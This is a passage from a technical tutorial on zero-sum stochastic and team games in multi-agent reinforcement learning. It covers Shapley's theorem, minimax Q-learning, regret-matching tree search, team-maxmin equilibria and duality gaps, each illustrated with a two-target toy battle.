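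OpenAI Five's designers modelled their rewards loosely on potentials and stated that the guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero earns a reward for gaining gold and keeps that reward when the gold is spent or lost, so a hero who gains, loses and regains the same gold is rewarded twice. With a true potential, losing the gold would cancel the first reward. The guarantees also do not cover team spirit, because it depends on the rewards of other agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates the general point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may want that result, but Garrido-Merchán argues that it should be reported as a change to the problem,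 not as a faster way to solve it.

A good potential can greatly reduce the learning needed. Lu and colleagues show that if $\Phi_i$ equals the player's equilibrium value in each state, the player can judge an action by its immediate shaped reward alone. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential is a guess. A bad guess doesn't change the equilibria, but it can slow learning.

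Shaping can also affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because the guarantee covers only the set of equilibria, as Garrido-Merchán notes. This matters little when each team acts as one player, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value. When teammates choose their actions separately, some equilibria can be worse for the team than others, and shaping may lead the agents to a bad one even though it leaves the set unchanged.

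## The value of a battle when each team acts as one player

Suppose each team has a commander who sees the whole state and picks every agent's action. A battle between many agents then becomes a two-player game, where each player's action is the joint action of their team. Phillips (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games*, makes this reduction for two-team zero-sum games in general. The reduction covers BiCNet's team reward but not its local rewards.

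Giving each team a commander is a strong assumption. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team with a shared reward as a single player that chooses joint actions is correct for a central planner but "silently false" for independent learners, who may not know which of several equally good joint actions their teammates will choose. In the toy battle, both soldiers firing at target 1 is as good as both firing at target 2, so without a commander they could easily split their fire.

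### Shapley's theorem

Take a zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose the commanders already had a number $V(s)$ for what each state is worth to Blue. Their choice in state $s$ would then be an ordinary matrix game, like matching pennies, with the entries

$$Q_V(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s').$$

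Each entry combines the immediate reward with the discounted worth of wherever the battle goes next. Write $\mathrm{val}$ for the value of a matrix game, and let $T$ be the operation that replaces the old numbers with the values of these matrix games:

$$(TV)(s) = \mathrm{val}\big[\,Q_V(s,\cdot,\cdot)\,\big].$$

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one function $V^*$ satisfies $V^* = TV^*$, and that $V^*(s)$ is the value of the whole game starting from $s$. He also showed that each player can secure this value with a stationary policy, by using an optimal mixed strategy for each state's matrix game.

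The proof has four steps. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, write out the first two in a few lines.

1. Changing every entry of a matrix game by at most $\delta$ changes its value by at most $\delta$. A mixed strategy that guaranteed $v$ before the change still guarantees at least $v - \delta$ after it.
2. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. The rewards in their matrices are the same, and the transition probabilities only take averages, so the entries differ by at most $\gamma d$. By the first step, $TV$ and $TW$ also differ by at most $\gamma d$. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks distances in this way a contraction.
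3. Applying $T$ again and again therefore brings any starting guess to a limit $V^*$ with $V^* = TV^*$. There cannot be a second solution, because applying $T$ would leave the distance between the two unchanged and also shrink it.
4. Let Blue play the optimal mixed strategy of the matrix game built from $V^*$ in every state. Whatever Red does, Blue's expected reward for the step plus $\gamma$ times the expected worth of the next state is at least $V^*(s)$. Over $n$ steps, Blue's expected discounted reward plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected worth of the final state is at least $V^*(s_0)$. The second part vanishes as $n$ grows, so Blue secures $V^*(s_0)$. The same argument shows that Red can hold Blue to that amount.

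The fourth step holds even if Red's policy isn't stationary. Red gains nothing by remembering the whole battle, as long as Blue's next random draw stays secret.

In Shapley's original game, a chance of stopping at each step replaces the discount factor. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* derive the bound that allows this. If no single payoff exceeds $M$ and the game stops with probability at least 0.1 at each step, the expected total cannot exceed $M/0.1 = 10M$. This bound disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, but the values still converge. Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman with proving that the undiscounted game has a value, equal to the limit of the discounted ones. This is compatible with Littman's remark that some undiscounted games have no optimal strategies, because a player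 in such a game can get as close to the value as it likes without reaching it.

The proof also gives a form of value iteration that solves a matrix game at each state instead of taking a maximum. In his retrospective, Littman recalls thinking of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, then learning that Shapley's convergence result dates from 1953 and MDPs from 1957.

### Solving the toy battle

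In the toy battle $V$ is a single number, and putting the worth of a win and of a failure into the table of outcomes gives this matrix game:

| Blue's joint action | Red shields 1 | Red shields 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire at 1 | $-0.5 + 0.45V$ | $1$ |
| Both fire at 2 | $1$ | $-0.5 + 0.45V$ |
| One fires at each | $-0.5 + 0.45V$ | $-0.5 + 0.45V$ |

$V$ cannot exceed 1, so a failure is always worth less than a win, and Blue's commander has no reason to split the fire. The other two rows are matching pennies with different numbers. Blue should pick either target with probability 1/2, and Red should shield either with probability 1/2. Blue then wins half the time at each step:

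$$V = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12(-0.5 + 0.45V) = 0.25 + 0.225V, \qquad V = \frac{0.25}{0.775} = \frac{10}{31} \approx 0.323.$$

Value iteration converges to the same value without algebra. Starting from a guess of 0, it produces 0.25, then $0.25 + 0.225 \times 0.25 \approx 0.306$, then 0.319, then 0.322. Shapley's theorem guarantees that each pass cuts the error to at most 90% of its previous size, but here each pass cuts it to 22.5%, because Blue fails half the time, survives half of its failures, and future value is multiplied by 0.9.

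If the discount factor represents a 10% chance that the engagement breaks off after each step that Blue survives, then Blue wins 64.5% of battles, Red destroys Blue in 32.3%, and 3.2% end with no result. The value is Blue's win rate minus its loss rate. Without discounting, the equation becomes $V = 0.25 + 0.25V$ and the value rises slightly to 1/3.

### What happens without randomising

Suppose that both commanders must use deterministic policies. If Blue commits first, Red shields whichever target Blue has chosen, and Blue fails at every step, as it would if its agents split their fire. Blue can therefore guarantee only about $-0.909$. A fixed schedule, such as alternating between the targets, does no better, since Red can follow the schedule too. If Red commits first, Blue fires at the unshielded target and gets 1. The duality gap, which is the difference between Blue's values when it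 commits last and when it commits first, is therefore about 1.909, compared with zero when both commanders can randomise.

BiCNet's minimax equation has this problem because its policies are deterministic. In the toy battle, the equation assigns Blue $-0.909$, while swapping the maximum and the minimum gives 1, and neither number is the value of the battle. The random element in BiCNet's action format doesn't fix this, because it lets an agent randomise between shooting and moving but not between two targets.

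The equation would be right if the enemy saw each move before answering it. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, note that both players always have optimal deterministic policies when they take turns. However, Becker and Sunberg warn against modeling simultaneous moves as turns, because the result is too optimistic for whichever agent moves last. The error is probably smaller in StarCraft than in the toy battle, since units see each other move many times a second and seldom have to commit to a guess.

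Peng and colleagues mention minimax Q-learning, which allows for randomisation, as the common solution for small problems. They call it intractable for complex games and fix the enemy's policy instead. A deterministic policy is good enough against a fixed enemy, but it may be good only against that enemy. For example, if Red shields target 1 with probability 0.6 every time, Blue's best response is to always fire at target 2, which gives Blue a value of $0.4/0.82 \approx 0.488$. A Red commander who noticed this could reduce the value of Blue's policy to $-0.909$.

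Training only against a perfect opponent gives Blue no incentive to randomise, even though randomising is safer than a predictable policy. If Red shields each target half the time, Blue earns 0.323 whether it randomises or always fires at target 1.

### Minimax Q-learning

Littman's minimax Q-learning finds the randomised policy from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. It differs from ordinary Q-learning in two ways. The table has an entry $Q(s,a,b)$ for every combination of state, own action and opponent's action, and the value of the next state comes from solving a matrix game instead of taking a maximum. One step goes as follows:

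1. In state $s$, the learner usually draws its action $a$ from its current mixed strategy. Some of the time (Littman used 20%) it picks an action uniformly at random in order to explore.
2. It observes the opponent's action $b$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It updates one entry: $Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$.
4. It solves the matrix game for state $s$. This means finding probabilities $\pi(a)$ and the largest number $v$ such that $\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b) \ge v$ for every opponent action $b$.
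5. It stores $\pi$ as its new strategy for $s$, sets $V(s) = v$, and lowers the learning rate $\alpha$ a little.

The fourth step is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. In the solved toy battle, a failure is worth about $-0.355$. If Blue fires at targets 1 and 2 with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the constraints are $-0.355p + (1-p) \ge v$ and $p - 0.355(1-p) \ge v$. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives $v \approx 0.323$.

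The first steps of learning show why the table should include the opponent's action. Every entry starts at zero, and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the first battle, both Blue agents fire at target 1, Red shields target 2, and Blue wins. The entry for that combination rises to 0.1, but $V$ stays at 0 because Red could have shielded target 1 instead, and the entry for that case is still 0. In the second battle, Blue fires at target 2, Red shields target 1, and Blue wins again. The linear program now mixes the two targets equally and raises $V$ to 0.05. Ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't take Red's action into account, would have set the value to 0.1 after the first win and favoured target 1 from then on.

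Littman tested the method in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players move at the same time, and a player who tries to step onto the other's square loses the ball. Any deterministic attack has a perfect defence, since the defender can stand in the square the attacker will try to enter. He trained four policies for a million steps each, using either minimax Q-learning or ordinary Q-learning, against either a random opponent or another learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and trained a new "challenger" to beat it.

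| Method and training opponent | Wins against random play | Wins against a hand-written program | Wins against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q, random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

On the first two tests alone, the best policy is the one that ordinary Q-learning produced in self-play. By luck, it had learned a perfect defence against the hand-written program, but it never scored against its challenger. The last column measures worst-case performance, which minimax Q-learning aims to maximise, but the figures are only an upper limit because a better challenger might have won more.

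An optimal policy would have broken even in that column, and 37.5% is well short of that. The two players can occupy 380 combinations of squares, and either may have the ball, so there are 760 states. Each player has five actions, which gives the table 19,000 entries. A million steps therefore update each entry only about 53 times on average, and surely far less often in rare positions.

### When minimax Q-learning converges

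In 1994 Littman could not prove that the method converges. Two years later, he and Szepesvári proved that it does, and *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) extended the approach to a wide family of learning methods. The table converges with probability 1 under nearly the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the learner must keep encountering every combination of state, own action and opponent's action. For each combination, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

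The proof also requires a limit on the rule that turns a table of Q-values into one number: the results for two tables must never differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries. The first step of Shapley's proof shows that the value of a matrix game meets this requirement. The Boltzmann-weighted average, a popular smooth substitute for the maximum, can violate it.

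Littman's soccer experiment did not satisfy the requirement on learning rates. He multiplied the learning rate by 0.9999954 after each step, so the rates add up to no more than about 217,000 however long the run. This probably made little difference over a million steps, but in a longer run with the same schedule the agent would eventually have stopped learning, whether or not it had reached the right answer.

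Encountering every combination is harder, because it depends on the opponent. If Red always shields target 1, Blue never learns what happens when Red shields target 2. Littman later acknowledged this as an important flaw in his test, because an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the game during training and leave it helpless elsewhere. He prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm that builds an approximate model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward wherever it has too little experience. This assumption leads the learner to explore unfamiliar states, and R-Max plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

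Convergence to the equilibrium can also lower an agent's payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that minimax Q-learning plays the equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. Against the Red commander who shields target 1 with probability 0.6, it earns 0.323, although it could earn 0.488. Littman's reply to this kind of complaint is that an opponent can trick an agent that keeps adapting by teaching it a bad policy and then taking advantage of it.

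### The number of joint actions

For a single commander with few options, all of this is practical. For a team, the number of rows in each matrix is the number of joint actions. Ten agents with eight actions each, say one for each compass direction, have

$$8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

joint actions. If the enemy team is the same size, the matrix for a single state has $8^{20} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$ entries. At four bytes per entry it would fill 4.6 million terabytes. A simulator running a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years to try each entry once, and the convergence theorem asks for infinitely many tries in every state.

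Blue can play optimally with far fewer joint actions than the matrix contains. If Red has $k$ actions, Blue always has an optimal mixed strategy that uses at most $k$ joint actions. In the toy battle, where Red has two actions, Blue mixes two joint actions. A commander facing an enemy with few actions therefore needs only a short list of plans, but finding the right ones among a billion is hard. Some methods, such as Hu and colleagues' FM3Q, avoid the full table by building the team's Q-values from separate parts for each agent.

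### Neural networks and tree search

Phillips describes Minimax-DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs its whole matrix of Q-values, one for each pair of actions. The learner solves this matrix game to get its training target. However, the paper's pseudocode takes the maximum and minimum over single actions. A learner that followed it literally would have the same problem as BiCNet and learn a value of $-0.909$ in the toy battle.

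Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game*, try to speed up this kind of learning through "successive over-relaxation". They multiply the usual target by a number $w$ of at least 1 and add $(1-w)$ times the value of the current state:

$$w\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big] + (1-w)\,V(s).$$

The correct value function still solves the modified equation. With $w = 1.2$ and a discount factor of 0.95, each pass should in theory reduce the error to 94% of its previous size, instead of 95%. In a soccer game with 121 states, the final training loss was 0.177 for the ordinary method, 0.021 at $w = 1.2$, and 0.356 at $w = 2$. In a game with 49 states, where a guard tries to intercept an invader heading for a door, the loss was 0.862 for the ordinary method and 0.143 at $w = 1.7$.

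A lower loss need not mean better play, because the loss measures how well the network matches its own targets, and $w$ changes those targets. The paper reports no win rates and no test against a challenger like Littman's. The theoretical speed-up also requires some chance of staying in the same state whatever the players do, because otherwise the current state's value enters with a negative weight. Soccer doesn't meet this condition, since a player who steps onto a free square always changes the state. The convergence proof covers only linear approximation, not the neural networks in the experiments. Lee (2023) had earlier analysed how fast the original minimax Q-learning converges in finite time.

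Tree search instead spends computation on the states that can follow from the present one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for turn-based games such as Go, combines such a search with a neural network that estimates the value of each position. Becker and Sunberg adapt the idea to simultaneous moves. Every node of their search tree is a matrix game, and the search looks ahead a fixed number of steps before relying on the network's estimate. Looking further ahead reduces the effect of errors in that estimate. By Shapley's contraction argument, an exact search of depth $D$ multiplies the maximum error by at most $\gamma^D$, which is about 0.59 for five steps at $\gamma = 0.9$.

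The program uses regret matching to approximately solve each matrix game. The two sides play the game many times. After each round, each side calculates how much higher its payoff would have been with each other action, and adds this difference to that action's total regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones. Suppose Blue fires at target 1 in the toy battle and Red shields it. Blue gets $-0.355$, but would have got 1 by firing at target 2, so the regret for target 2 is 1.355 and Blue fires there next. The latest strategies may keep swinging, but the averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium. With payoffs between $-1$ and 1 and three actions per player, 1,200 rounds are enough to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1.

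To save rounds, the program can start from regrets and strategies that a network has learned from earlier searches. Becker and Sunberg tested this in a pursuit game in which an attacker steers towards a goal and a defender tries to intercept it. After 64 updates, starting from accurate earlier regrets reduced the average Nash gap (the total the two players could still gain by deviating) from 0.251 to 0.150. This still helped when the transferred numbers had errors of up to 0.1, but with errors of 0.2 it was better to start from scratch.

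Three versions of the program also played each other, with each version taking both sides. In the pursuit game, search with learned values beat plain search by 0.60 per game, while adding learned regrets gained only about 0.05 more in direct play. In a second game, where one satellite tries to keep another in view, search with learned values beat plain search by 1.48 points. The full version, which also used learned regrets, beat plain search by 2.78 and the values-only version by 0.73, with a standard error of 0.30. Each version was a single trained model, so these margins could partly reflect a lucky training run.

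Both test games have one agent per side. For a team, every node of the tree would need a row for each joint action, and the number of rounds in the regret guarantee grows in proportion to the number of rows. With three actions, a bound of 0.1 takes 1,200 rounds at a node. With ten agents choosing among eight actions each, the same bound would take about $4.3 \times 10^{11}$ rounds.

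## Equilibrium when teammates choose separately

Suppose Blue has no commander in the toy battle. Its two agents still see the whole battlefield, want the same result and can agree on a plan beforehand, but during the battle each agent picks its own target using its own random numbers.

### The toy battle without a commander

Let the two agents fire at target 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Blue wins the step with probability $p_1p_2$ if Red shields target 2, and with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ if Red shields target 1. A Red commander who knows these probabilities, but not the draws, picks the shield that leaves Blue with the smaller one. Multiplying the two gives

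$$p_1(1-p_1)\cdot p_2(1-p_2) \;\le\; \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16},$$

so the smaller one cannot exceed 1/4. Blue reaches 1/4 if each agent picks either target with probability 1/2. A commander would win half the time. Separate agents do worse because they split their fire in half of all steps, which always fails.

If Blue wins each step with probability $w$, the value of the battle satisfies

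$$V = w + (1-w)(-0.5+0.45V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1.5w-0.5}{0.55+0.45w}.$$

With $w = 1/2$ this is the commander's value, $10/31 \approx 0.323$. With $w = 1/4$ it is $-0.125/0.6625 = -10/53 \approx -0.189$. If the discount factor again stands for the chance that the engagement continues, Blue now wins 37.7% of battles and loses 56.6%, compared with 64.5% and 32.3% under a commander. Blue has the same weapons and information as before, and the only change is that its two agents no longer share a coin flip hidden from Red.

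The order of commitment now matters even though everyone may randomise. If Red must announce its probabilities first, it does best to shield each target half the time. Blue's agents can then both fire at target 1, which wins half of all steps and is worth 0.323. The duality gap is therefore about 0.511. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) derives the same pair of probabilities, 1/4 and 1/2, for a matching-pennies game between a team of two and one opponent. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply here because separate agents cannot produce the mixture "both at target 1 half the time, both at target 2 otherwise", although they can produce either of these joint actions on its own.

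### Why past actions cannot serve as a secret signal

The battle can last several steps, so the agents might try to use earlier events as a shared coin flip. For example, they could agree to both fire at whichever target agent 1 chose last time, since that choice was random and both agents saw it. But Red saw it too, and a Red commander who knows the rule will shield that target.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, give a short argument that a signal the opponent also sees never improves the team's guarantee. Of all the results the signal could show, at least one is best for the team against an opponent who has also seen it. A team that ignores the signal and always plays as if it had shown that result does at least as well as a team that uses the signal.

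Private memory does not help either. An agent can remember random numbers it drew earlier, but it learns nothing from them about its teammate's draws. Given everything both teams have seen, the agents' next choices are statistically independent, so Red can hold Blue to a 1/4 chance at every step. Therefore $-0.189$ is the best value that any Blue policy can guarantee, even one that depends on the history.

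This argument requires Red to see Blue's actions. Suppose instead that Red learns only that an attack failed, while each agent sees where the other fired. After a first failure with the shield on target 1, three cases are equally likely: both agents fired at target 1, only agent 1 did, or only agent 2 did. The agents can agree to both fire at target 1 next in the second case, both fire at target 2 in the third, and choose separately in the first. Whatever Red shields, Blue then wins the second step with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac5{12}$, well above 1/4. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyses a general version, first studied by Gossner and Tomala, in which teammates see one another's past actions and the opponent gets only an imperfect signal of them. The team's guarantee is the same whether or not it also sees that signal.

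### Four equilibrium concepts

When teammates choose separately, there are at least four concepts of equilibrium, which differ in the deviations they rule out and in what teammates share. One concept was enough when each side had a commander.

| Concept | Who may deviate | What teammates share during play | Does it exist? | Is its value unique? | Blue's value in the toy battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
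| Agent-level Nash equilibrium | One agent at a time | Nothing | Always | No | $-0.909$, $-0.189$ |
| Team-level Nash equilibrium | A whole team at once | Nothing, or a secret random signal | Always with the signal, not always without | Yes, where it exists | 0.323 with the signal, no equilibrium without |
| Team-maxmin equilibrium | One agent at a time, or the single opponent | Nothing | Always, against a single opponent | Yes | $-0.189$ |
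| Correlated team-maxmin equilibrium | A whole team at once | A secret random signal | Always | Yes | 0.323 |

An agent-level Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which every agent is a separate player. Every finite one-step game has one by Nash's theorem, and Fink showed in 1964 that discounted stochastic games with finitely many states and actions have one in stationary policies. Different equilibria can give the team very different payoffs.

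A team-level Nash equilibrium must also withstand joint deviations by teammates. The toy battle has no such equilibrium if teammates cannot share randomness. If Red shields one target more often, Blue's best joint reply is for both agents to fire at the other, and Red then gains by shielding that target instead. If Red shields both targets equally often, Blue's best joint replies are for both agents to fire at target 1 or both at target 2. Without shared randomness, the agents can only be sure of firing at the same target if they settle on one and never vary it, and Red would then shield that target. In general, a team-level equilibrium exists without shared randomness only if the duality gap is zero, and its value is then the same as with commanders.

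The team-maxmin equilibrium comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, who considered a team against a single adversary. The agents choose the separate mixed strategies that give the team the highest guaranteed payoff:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\;\min_{y}\; u(x_1,\dots,x_k,y).$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s mixed strategy, $y$ is the adversary's, and $u$ is the team's expected payoff. Von Stengel and Koller proved that the adversary always has a strategy that forms an agent-level Nash equilibrium with this choice, and that no other agent-level equilibrium is better for the team.

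It is not obvious that the adversary has one strategy that deters every agent from deviating. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the adversary has no such strategy. By the minimax theorem, the agents then have replacement strategies $\hat x_i$ with the following property: if one agent switches to its replacement while the others stay put, the team's payoff, averaged over which agent switches, exceeds the guaranteed payoff whatever the adversary does.
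2. Let every agent use its replacement with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one agent switches is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more do is of order $\varepsilon^2$.
3. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from simultaneous ones. The team's guaranteed payoff has risen, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest possible.

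Iimura extends the theorem to infinite sets of actions, such as angles and distances, under conditions on the payoff's continuity. The idea also applies to stochastic games in which every agent sees the state and all past actions. Shapley's equation then uses the best payoff a team can guarantee when its members choose separately, instead of the value of each state's matrix game. Changing every payoff by at most $\delta$ still changes this guarantee by at most $\delta$, so value iteration converges as before. For the toy battle, it converges to $-0.189$.

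Red's strategy in this equilibrium is weaker than a minimax strategy. Red shields each target half the time, so neither Blue agent gains by deviating alone. But Blue would get 0.323 if both agents always fired at target 1. Iimura notes that the adversary's strategy is vulnerable to deviations by several agents at once.

In a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium, the team draws a joint action from one probability distribution, and the opponent cannot see the draw. Each team is then equivalent to a single player, so the results for commanders apply again, including the existence of a unique value. If both teams have secret signals, a pair of such policies is the same as a team-level Nash equilibrium, but the two concepts can differ without those signals. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) makes the corresponding point about minimax, that swapping the maximum and the minimum can change the value only for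 teams without correlation.

Papers name these concepts differently. Liu and colleagues use "Nash equilibrium" for the agent-level concept, whereas Farina uses "Team Nash equilibrium" for teammates who can talk privately throughout the game. The correlated concept is called CTME in some papers and TMECor in others, usually ones about hidden information. It differs from the "correlated equilibrium" of general game theory, where a device advises all players, including opponents, and no player can gain by ignoring its own advice. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that team games are equivalent to two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall, so the same problem is also studied under that name. Blue's two agents are like a commander who chooses one target and forgets it before choosing the other.

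"No communication" has two meanings. Farina describes the team-maxmin equilibrium as the case where teammates never communicate, while Iimura lets them talk before the game but not during it. Iimura's version is easier to justify because the agents need some way to settle on the best strategies. They may know each other's probabilities exactly but still have no shared secret random draw.

### Equilibria that are bad for the team

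The toy battle has an agent-level equilibrium in which Blue never wins. Both Blue agents always fire at target 1, and Red always shields it. If one agent switches to target 2, the team's fire is split, which also fails, so Blue gains only if both switch together. Red has no reason to move the shield. Blue's value is $-0.909$, the worst possible.

*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses the one-step version of this game, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a failure. The team gets 1/4 in the team-maxmin equilibrium and 0 in the bad equilibrium, so the ratio of the two payoffs is infinite. This ratio therefore has no general bound, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 and 1.

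In an example from Liu and colleagues, a team can be stuck in this way even without a shield to guess. Each of the two teams has two agents, who each choose 0 or 1. If both opponents choose 0, the first team's reward is as follows.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | −1 | 2 |

All four agents choosing 0 is an agent-level equilibrium. Either agent on the first team would lower the reward by changing its action alone, but the two would raise it from 1 to 2 by changing their actions together. A flanking attack that needs two units has this structure. If learning stops at this equilibrium, a test that changes one agent's action at a time will not detect that the team could do better.

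### How much a shared signal is worth

If the agents reach the team-maxmin equilibrium, the only remaining loss comes from the lack of a shared signal. Basilico and colleagues bound this loss for one-step games with payoffs between 0 and 1. With $k$ teammates who have $m$ actions each, the correlated value is at most $m^{k-1}$ times the team-maxmin value.

The bound is exact for a game in which the team gets 1 if all its agents and the adversary choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. Teammates who share a secret signal can choose one of the $m$ actions together and succeed with probability $1/m$, while $k$ teammates who choose separately succeed with probability $1/m^k$. For ten agents with eight actions each, the ratio of these probabilities is $8^9$, or about 134 million.

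To prove that the ratio is never larger, Basilico and colleagues turn a correlated plan into separate strategies. One agent plays each action as often as it would under the plan, and every other agent chooses uniformly among the actions it uses in the plan. A joint action that had probability $P$ under the plan then has probability at least $P/m^{k-1}$.

If each agent keeps its own frequencies from the plan, a planned joint action can become much rarer. Suppose a two-agent plan has both agents attack together in 1% of steps and both wait in the other 99%. If each independently attacks 1% of the time, they attack together in only one step in 10,000. Under Basilico and colleagues' rule, one agent attacks 1% of the time and the other 50%, so they attack together in one step in 200.

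The average loss can be far smaller than the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each of many sizes, with two to four teammates, and found average ratios close to 1. With two teammates, the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because for larger games the solver found only a lower bound on the team-maxmin value. But random payoffs rarely reward several agents for choosing matching targets, whereas combat often depends on concentrating fire. They also tested structured classes of games, and in one of these, a model of price competition, the signal seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

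These bounds apply to a single step. Over many steps, a team can sometimes do without the signal by being patient. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots have to get through a guarded door. At each step, both robots choose whether to cross or hide, while the guard scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone succeeds if the guard is scanning the other one, and otherwise the team can try again. If both cross at once, they break in the narrow doorway and the team fails for good.

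With a secret shared coin, the robots choose at random which of them crosses, and one gets through eventually with probability 1. Without one, let each robot cross with a small probability $\varepsilon$. At each step the team succeeds with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and breaks down with probability $\varepsilon^2$, so its chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2} = 1-\varepsilon.$$

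The robots can therefore get as close to certain success as they like by being slow, but discounting removes much of this advantage. With a reward of 1 for success and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best crossing probability is about 0.24, which gives a value of 0.577, compared with 0.909 for robots that share a coin. In the toy battle, being slow does not help, because every step without a win exposes Blue to destruction.

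### Schulman and Vazirani's duality gap

In the toy battle, only Blue lacks a commander. When both teams consist of separate agents, each team is at a disadvantage if it has to commit first. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) works out how large the combined disadvantage can be.

Their game has two teams of $k$ agents, and every agent chooses 0 or 1. A team acts in unison if all its agents choose the same number. The payoffs, which lie between $-1$ and 1, follow these rules:

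- If only one team acts in unison, that team wins.
- If both do, they play matching pennies: one team wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ.
- If neither does, the game is a draw.

With a commander on each side this is just matching pennies, and its value is 0. Now let the agents of team A commit first to separate mixed strategies, where agent $i$ chooses 0 with probability $p_i$. The chance that they all choose 0 is $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, and the chance that they all choose 1 is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$. As in the toy battle, the product of these two numbers is at most $(1/4)^k$, so the smaller one is at most $2^{-k}$. Team B answers in unison with the number that loses only in this less likely case. Its expected payoff is at least

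$$1 - 2\cdot 2^{-k} = 1 - 2^{1-k}.$$

If team B commits first, team A can do the same to it. The duality gap is therefore

$$2\left(1-2^{1-k}\right).$$

| Agents per team | Payoff when committing first | Payoff when committing last | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −0.9375 | +0.9375 | 1.875 |

Payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, so the order in which the teams commit can change a team's payoff by at most 2. With five agents per team, the difference is already close to that maximum.

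No other game with two actions per agent and payoffs in this range has a larger gap. Basilico and colleagues' construction quickly shows why. It turns a commander's optimal plan, worth $v$, into separate strategies that follow the plan with probability $c = 2^{1-k}$. In the worst case the team gets $-1$ whenever it departs from the plan, so it gets at least $cv - (1-c)$ overall and loses at most $(1-c)(1+v)$ compared with having a commander. The other team, whose value is $-v$, loses at most $(1-c)(1-v)$. The two losses add up to $2(1-c)$, which is the formula above. Schulman and Vazirani prove the bound with a different set of separate strategies, and call each team's loss its "defensive gap". For more than two actions per agent, they show that the largest gap approaches 2 exponentially fast as teams grow.

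A team can be at a disadvantage even if only some of its agents commit early. In the unison game, if two agents of one team commit before anyone on the other side, the other team can guarantee at least 1/2 regardless of team size, because the two agents' choices limit the probability of one of the unison actions to at most 1/4. An enemy that has learned the habits of two agents in a large squad may therefore need to know little about the rest. This is not true of every game. Schulman and Vazirani construct another in which the duality gap is at least 2/9 for teams of two or more, but swapping two consecutive commitments changes the value only by an amount of order $1/k$.

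Schulman and Vazirani describe their examples of large gaps as highly structured and leave open which natural conditions keep the gap small. The table gives worst cases, so the gap in a typical battle may be much smaller.

### Which concept fits which forces

The simplest case is a common controller, where one program sees the state and sends every unit its command, as when a single player controls an army in StarCraft. The team can then draw joint actions, and the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium applies. But if the program computes a separate distribution for each unit and samples from each one independently, Blue again gets $-0.189$.

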